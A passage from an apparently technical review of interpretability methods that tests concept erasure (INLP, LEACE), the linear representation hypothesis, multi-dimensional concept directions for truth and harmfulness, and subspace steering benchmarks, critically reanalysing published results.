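After Jiang removed one direction from the activations, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. The two exceptions were Mamba networks trained on Parity. Removing the direction caused a relative drop in the networks' own accuracy of between 0 and 0.049 on Parity and S3. On Dyck-2 the networks lost almost a third of their accuracy, even though the new probe was as accurate as before. Because a new probe could usually still recover the property, neither the small drops nor the large one showed what happens when the property is gone.

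Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the same value twice, (*y*, *y*). Suppose *y* is 1 or −1, each half the time, and the probe uses only the first number. The table extends the example to three networks that read the activation differently, and adds the direction of the mean difference.

| Direction removed | New activation | New probe | Network reads first number | Network reads second number | Network reads their sum |
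|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (*y*, *y*) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0), the probe direction | (0, *y*) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 1), the mean difference | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the probe direction gives a misleading zero in two of the three networks. The network that reads the sum uses the first number, but the second number is enough to give the same answer. Removing the mean difference also takes away only one direction, but it gives the right result in all three networks.

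By the equal-means theorem, removing one direction can linearly erase parity, while erasing S3 requires removing at most five dimensions and Dyck-2 at most ten. Removing all the rows of the probe's weights also didn't stop a new probe from reading the property, but those rows need not span the same subspace as the differences between the class means. Jiang's experiment therefore shows that removing a probe's own direction usually isn't enough to erase a property, but it doesn't rule out that removing a different single direction would be.

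### Reading and changing the same activations

A small drop can also come from errors in the procedure. For example, it is easy to train the probe on one set of activations and intervene on another without noticing. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the running total, which does not yet include that output. A researcher who saves only the running total gets the activation from one block earlier, which can differ from the right one by more than 90% of its length at either end of the network. For some transformers, common software returns the last layer's activation after a final normalisation, while an intervention changes it before that step.

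This error affected Jiang's own results. An earlier analysis suggested that a pretrained Mamba model had no layer where removing the probe direction hurt its performance on Dyck-2. When Jiang used the same activations for the probe and the intervention, the relative drop in performance was 0.46 at layer 19, but less than 0.01 at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

Rescaling the activations before training the probe can cause another error. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale means dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its activation, which can turn the direction towards activations that hardly vary. In the same Mamba model trained on Parity, the variance along the converted direction was no higher than along a random one, and removing the direction barely lowered accuracy. Jiang therefore treats single-direction results as uninterpretable if the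 variance along the direction is less than three times that along a random one.

The choice of layer can create a false result. Probes on Dyck-2 are often perfect in several layers, so the "best" layer depends on how the software breaks ties. For the small Mamba networks, the "best" layer was the third with two seeds and the fourth with the other two. Removing the direction caused a relative drop of 0.12 to 0.14 in the third layer and none in the fourth, so the choice of layer produced what looked like a difference between networks.

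### Removing up to 100 directions

Jiang then ran INLP with a limit of 100 directions. As a control, Jiang removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives averages over four seeds for Parity, where guessing scores 0.50, and S3, where it scores 0.17.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe | Erasure complete with every seed? | Relative drop | Random subspace |
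|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 | no | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | yes | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | yes | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | no | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, GRU | 100 | 0.65 | no | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 0.19 | no | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| S3, Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | no | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | yes | 0.98 | 0.02 |
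| S3, LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | no | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| S3, GRU | 100 | 0.35 | no | 0.85 | 0.03 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their advantage over guessing, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 0.04 of it. A researcher who had removed only one direction would have wrongly concluded that these networks hardly use the property. In most of the networks for Parity and S3, the property becomes readable only in the last layer, just before the output layer has to use it.

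The size of the contrast is less certain. The largest single-direction drop in the main results of Jiang's paper is 4.9%, but an appendix gives drops on Parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and does not explain the difference. The transformer's 32% is still far below its drop of 0.95 after INLP, but Mamba's 19% is much closer to its drop of 0.46.

The erasure was also incomplete in most of the nine combinations with a large drop. It was complete with every seed only in the two with Mamba-2. In the LSTM networks trained on Parity, a new probe was still right 86% of the time after INLP removed 100 directions, yet the networks did little better than guessing. By Jiang's own argument, such a drop shows that a network needs the directions INLP removed, but can't show that it needs the property, and Jiang limits the claim accordingly.

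Mamba on Parity is the exception in the table. The drop averaged 0.46 but varied widely between seeds. In one of the four networks, INLP removed only 23 directions and a new probe then scored 0.514, but the network still solved the task. This is hard to explain, because only a normalisation step and the output layer come after this activation. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form, such as the length of the activation, which the normalisation then made available to the output layer. The new probe may also have missed a remaining linear signal.

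On Dyck-2, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions in every network, and the random control became destructive too, with relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. Removing 100 of 128 random directions shrinks most signals without reversing them. This may matter little for a yes-or-no answer such as parity, but it makes it harder to tell eleven depths apart. Jiang therefore also compared the networks after removing only 32 directions:

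| Network on Dyck-2 | Drop after INLP | Drop after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The evidence is clear for the first three networks and weaker for the LSTM and GRU, because their random controls did considerable damage even at this size.

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models after training them further on Parity and Dyck-2. Each activation vector contains 768 numbers, and INLP could remove up to 256 directions. A new probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. On Parity, the relative drop was still 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces. On Dyck-2, Pythia's drop was 0.92, but removing random directions also caused a drop of 0.42.

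These experiments compare removing one badly chosen direction with removing many. They don't measure the networks' accuracy after removing only the differences between the class means, by mean projection or LEACE, which is the comparison the theorem suggests. With 128 numbers per activation and 64,000 independent examples, this erasure would be almost complete, because sampling error would leave the best linear classifier for parity at about 52% on new data. If the networks' accuracy then fell as far as it did after INLP, removing one direction would support the same conclusion as removing up to 100. It might not fall that far, because in BERT the smaller erasures did much less damage than INLP.

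### Predicting the effect of an edited review

Random directions and new probes can expose a bad intervention, but they don't measure the true effect of the concept. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measured that effect by having crowdworkers edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews, changing what the text implied about the food, service, noise or ambiance and keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text, marking every aspect as positive, negative or not mentioned and giving an overall score from one to five stars.

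The true effect of an edit is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. An explanation method has to predict this difference from the original review. Its error is the distance between its prediction and the true difference, averaged over all pairs. Goyal and colleagues had averaged the effect of a concept over many images, whereas this benchmark scores the prediction for each text.

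Abraham and colleagues adapted both methods to this task. For TCAV, they used the derivative of each class score along the CAV. For INLP, they removed the concept from the activation and used the result in place of the edited review's activation. Their baseline, which needs no access to the network's activations, was the classifier's output for another real review that already had the desired combination of aspects.

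The comparison also included four other methods, and most of the methods tested could not beat a simple baseline. Abraham and colleagues used three distance measures that weight the direction and size of an effect differently, and the results largely agreed.

Part of the difficulty is that neither TCAV nor INLP takes the new value of the concept into account. In one of the benchmark's illustrations, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor, complains about the waiter and gives four stars. The score falls to two stars if the review calls the lobster terrible instead, and to three if it doesn't mention the food. For a classifier that predicts these scores exactly, the true effects are −2 and −1, but a method that ignores the new value gives the same estimate for both changes. The best single estimate, −1.5, is wrong by half a star each time. Removing information about food with INLP is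 closer to not mentioning the food than to criticising it.

TCAV and INLP also do nothing to separate aspects that tend to occur together, such as good food and good service. Only two of the other methods in the comparison tried to correct for this.

The benchmark dates from 2022, and its results apply to the versions of these methods that existed then. Researchers can now use LEACE and mean-difference CAVs instead, and the modified LEACE of He and colleagues could separate food from service if both have labels. But none of these methods takes into account the new value that the edit gives the concept. An interchange or a flip to a chosen value could do so, and researchers could check the prediction directly against the edited reviews.

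## Is one direction enough to represent a concept?

In CEBaB's restaurant reviews, the food can be good, bad or not mentioned, but TCAV represents this concept with a single direction. Many studies of language models also assume one direction per concept. That assumption is hard to test, because many different directions can change an output that depends on only one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

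The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out to make it precise, since researchers use "linear" in three senses:

- Differences between related words are parallel, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man".
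- A linear probe can predict the concept, for example whether a text is in English or French.
- Adding a direction to the activations changes the concept's value, for example from "king" to "queen".

The last step of a language model connects the three. Let λ be the final activation for a text, and γ(*y*) the weights with which the output layer scores the word *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ · γ(*y*)), so

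log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

Park and colleagues average such differences over many pairs of words that differ only in the concept, then scale the result to length 1. If the differences are parallel, one step in λ shifts the odds of every pair the same way. Park and colleagues also prove that a concept's direction among the word weights corresponds to a linear probe, and its direction among the activations corresponds to steering.

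These two directions can look different because the model's predictions do not determine the angles between vectors. Suppose two word vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we multiply the first number of every word vector by 10 and divide the first number of every activation by 10, the products λ · γ(*y*) stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the two word vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), only 11 degrees apart. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, and use it to translate between probing and steering directions. They find directions of this kind in LLaMA-2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

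### Concepts with several values

One direction can connect the two values in the male–female example. Suppose instead that a layer represents mammals, birds and fish as the corners of a triangle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The score for each class is the inner product of the activation with that class's corner.

Starting from (0, 0), a step along (0, 1) raises the score for birds, and a step in the opposite direction raises the score for fish. No step along this line gives mammals the highest score. On every other line through (0, 0), at least one of the three animals never gets the highest score, so this concept needs two dimensions.

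A concept whose *K* values are represented by equally distant points needs *K* − 1 dimensions, which is also the most that linear erasure ever has to remove. Many concepts need fewer. The days of the week, for example, tend to form a circle, so all seven values fit in two dimensions.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", which they represent as vectors, and to concepts with several values, which they represent as polytopes, such as triangles or tetrahedra. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical response, reports that the same polytopes and right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Finding the predicted shape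 is therefore weak evidence that the model organises the concept that way.

### One dimension, many effective directions

Counting the directions that can change the output overcounts a concept's dimensions, because an effective direction only has to satisfy an inequality. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition that requires, among other conditions, that adding the direction makes the concept more probable.

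Suppose the output depends on the activation only through *g* · *h*, where the gradient *g* has length 1. The representation that matters to this output then has one dimension. A step of length α along a direction *u* changes the output by

α(*g* · *u*)

Moving in any direction that has a positive inner product with *g* therefore raises the output. If *g* is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, each of the five coordinate directions has an inner product of 0.45 with it. These directions are perpendicular to one another, but a step along any of them that is √5 (about 2.2) times as long as a step along *g* has the same effect. Any combination of them with non-negative weights also raises the output.

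In an activation with 4,096 numbers, the same construction gives 4,096 perpendicular directions, and each needs a step 64 times as long. Side effects would make steps that long useless in practice, but five or ten effective directions are easy to get from a single relevant one.

A direction can raise the output even if it is perpendicular to the mean difference. In the earlier example with mean difference (2, 2) and gradient (−0.3, 1), a step of length 1 along the mean difference raises the output by 0.49, while a step of the same length along the perpendicular direction (−1, 1)/√2 raises it by 0.92.

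Counting dimensions means finding how many independent quantities the output depends on. One test is to hold the first component fixed and check whether the other directions still affect the output. In the example with five directions, they would have no effect.

### Cones of directions for truth

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions that affect whether a model answers factual questions correctly. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The search then optimised a set of perpendicular vectors *v* to reduce a loss with three terms:

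*L* = λ₁*L*add + λ₂*L*ablate + λ₃*L*retain

- *L*add is low when adding *v* to the activations for a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- *L*ablate is low when ablating *v* from the activations for a true statement makes the model answer "No".
- *L*retain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs with and without the intervention, measured on 30-token continuations of ordinary instructions.

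A cone contains every nonzero combination of the resulting vectors with non-negative weights. The one-dimensional case is the mean difference. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from each cone, ablated them, and recorded the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
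| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

In the three larger models, almost any direction from a five-dimensional cone could make correct answers wrong, but in the two smaller ones, the larger cones worked much less well. Side effects were small in the four models tested for them. The average divergence on 200 ordinary instructions was between 0.026 and 0.045, but the search had been trained to keep it low on instructions of the same kind.

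Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions causally mediate truth in the larger models. The experiments show that many directions can change the answers, but a single dimension could explain this. Ablating a direction can also succeed even if the direction carries no component of truth of its own. As an earlier example showed, ablation to zero can reverse an output mainly because of a number that normally doesn't affect it.

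The directions might also represent agreement instead of truth. Both kinds of intervention treat "Yes" as the answer for true statements, so a direction that makes "Yes" more likely would satisfy both terms of the loss. Yu and colleagues found that the choice between "yes/no" and "true/false" made little difference, and that models sometimes switched to "Sí" or "Nein" when they could use any word. These results suggest that the directions affect more than one word, but are consistent with either agreement or truth. Asking whether a statement is false would distinguish the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

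Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mean difference. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and the others had similarities of about 0.00000001 or less. They interpret this as additional structure that the mean difference misses. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 to 0.02, so values this close to zero probably come from how the search constructs its vectors.

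They could not give the vectors meaningful labels, but suggest these may correspond to certainty or to particular kinds of fact. The same method found no meaningful cone for sentiment, and an attempt to find one for toxicity also failed. Researchers disagree about whether a model's tendency to refuse requests has one dimension or several.

### Truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that probes for truth can fail on negated statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure with a two-dimensional subspace that they found in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction in this subspace separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The second direction also separates them, but true and false swap sides for negated statements.

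Suppose the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second number equals the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

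A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two numbers. If the second number is less noisy, training may produce a direction such as (1, 2), which misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement produces (1, 0).

So in this model, describing how true and false statements differ takes two dimensions, but identifying the true ones takes only one. Bürger and colleagues used this account to build a detector that classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and also worked on more complex lies. Their evidence for a second component differs from the evidence for cones because the component's value changes with a known property of the sentence, while the vectors in a cone have in common only that they change the answer.

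### Fifty-five probes for harmfulness

Harmfulness covers many topics, from scams to racial hatred, which might each have their own direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each category of harmful question. They trained each probe to distinguish questions in its category from ordinary instructions, using ten examples of each. The probes' average accuracy was about 90%.

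To find out how many dimensions the probes share, Shah and colleagues put the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and calculated its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order. The squared singular values show how the total squared length of the weights divides among perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest *m* for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²)/(σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

With τ = 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. In those layers, a single direction therefore accounts for nearly all of the probes' weights.

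The design of the probes makes a large common part likely, because all 55 learn to separate harmful questions from the same kind of ordinary instruction. Their weights can agree on this distinction and still differ by category. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a vector of length *r* that is perpendicular to the shared one and to those of all the other probes. The dominant direction then accounts for the following share of the squared length:

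(55 + *r*²)/[55(1 + *r*²)]

With *r* = 0.23, this is 95%, so the effective rank is 1 even though the 55 weight vectors span 55 dimensions. Training probes to distinguish one harmful category from the others would remove most of the shared part and test whether the categories have their own directions. The remaining differences between the existing probes showed little sign that they do. When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the broader groups of categories no better than chance.

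They also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, which was still right about 87% of the time. They suggest that each category may therefore be represented nonlinearly. But the experiments with INLP gave similar results for properties that can be linearly erased by removing a single, better-chosen direction, so the new probes' accuracy doesn't show that one dimension is too few.

Shah and colleagues then compared ablating all 55 directions with ablating only the dominant one. The table gives the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests.

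| Model and activations | No ablation | All 55 directions | Dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention output | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama, residual stream | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen2-7B | 92% | 94% | 92% |

They take the similar results of the two ablations on Llama's attention output as support for a one-dimensional account, but neither ablation had a clear effect. With 100 requests, a share of 89% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so most of these differences could be chance. Two interventions that do almost nothing will have similar results whether or not the account is correct.

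Steering away from the dominant direction worked better. On Llama's attention output, it nearly eliminated harmful responses but slightly lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. On the residual stream it brought no consistent improvement, and in Qwen it reduced harmful responses without eliminating them. Steering lowered the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50% in Llama but left it at 100% in Qwen. One direction can have a large effect on harmful responses in some settings. The experiment did not steer with the other directions, so it can't show whether using several would have worked better.

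### Subspaces for animals, countries and days

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared single directions with subspaces for six concepts that have many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They tested four language models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They fitted each subspace to activations collected just before a model would name an example of the concept, such as at the end of "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is".

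Most of the methods produce an affine subspace, which need not pass through zero. Its points have the form

*s* = *Lz* + *b*

The *k* columns of *L* are perpendicular directions, *z* contains *k* coordinates, and the offset *b* is the average activation for the concept. The directions in *L* can come from the differences between the mean activations for every pair of values, such as lion and owl, or from the weights of a linear probe.

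Appapogu and colleagues drew random coordinates *z* from a bell curve centred on zero and moved the model's activation partway towards the resulting point while the model answered an unrelated instruction. As in AXBENCH, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expression of the concept, fluency and relevance.

The evaluation also includes a diversity score, because a model that mentions a lion in every answer has not covered the concept "animals". This score is the sum of two normalised entropies, one for the individual examples and one for categories such as mammals and birds. Entropy is zero when every answer names the same thing and highest when the answers are evenly spread. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four ratings.

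| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction, mean difference | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Subspace from mean differences | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Random points around the offset | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

Subspaces scored higher than single directions in every model, although in Llama the difference was small compared with the variation between concepts and datasets. Prompting scored higher than both in every model except the smallest.

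Little of the subspaces' advantage came from diversity. The mean-difference subspace scored 1.41 to 1.53 on diversity, compared with 1.34 to 1.42 for the single direction. The gap was larger for whether the answers mentioned the concept at all, where the subspace scored 0.94 to 1.64 and the single direction 0.40 to 0.75.

The offset explains much of this gap. Suppose mammals average (5, 1), birds (5, −1), and everything else (0, 0). The difference between mammals and birds points along (0, 1), which distinguishes the two kinds of animal but doesn't separate animals from everything else. Adding the offset (5, 0) gives points of the form (5, *z*), which represent animals of different kinds, whereas points of the form (0, *z*) need not represent animals at all. Setting the offset to zero lowered the scores in all four models.

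The single directions were at a disadvantage because they had no offset. Appapogu and colleagues also sampled the coordinate along each direction from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the sampled points would lie on the side away from the concept. They tried ordinary steering too, which always adds the direction with the chosen sign, but found that the answers often narrowed to a few examples. The sampling may also explain why ReFT-r1, the best of the single directions in AXBENCH, did worse here than the mean difference.

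A fairer test of dimension is to keep the offset and vary *k*. Appapogu and colleagues did this with values from 1 to 16. In Gemma-3-1B the scores hardly changed, with slight improvements for some concepts, so one direction around a good offset was nearly as effective as 16. The main comparison therefore gives little evidence about how many dimensions these concepts need. The result doesn't show that one direction can distinguish all animals, because the instruction and the model's own word choices also add variety.

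The offset wasn't enough by itself in the larger models, where random points around it scored poorly. These points differ from the offset in every direction, including many unrelated to the concept, so the low scores may partly reflect damage from irrelevant changes. Testing the offset without random variation would help show how much those changes lowered the scores.

For days of the week, the benchmark also included a curve through the average activations for the seven days. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, higher than the mean-difference subspace (1.76) and prompting (1.87). The curve and the subspace scored almost the same in Qwen (1.73 and 1.71), but the subspace scored higher than the curve in Llama (1.81 compared with 1.71). A curve can follow the order of the days more closely than a flat subspace, but the method needs values with a known order, so it can't yet represent animals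 or countries.
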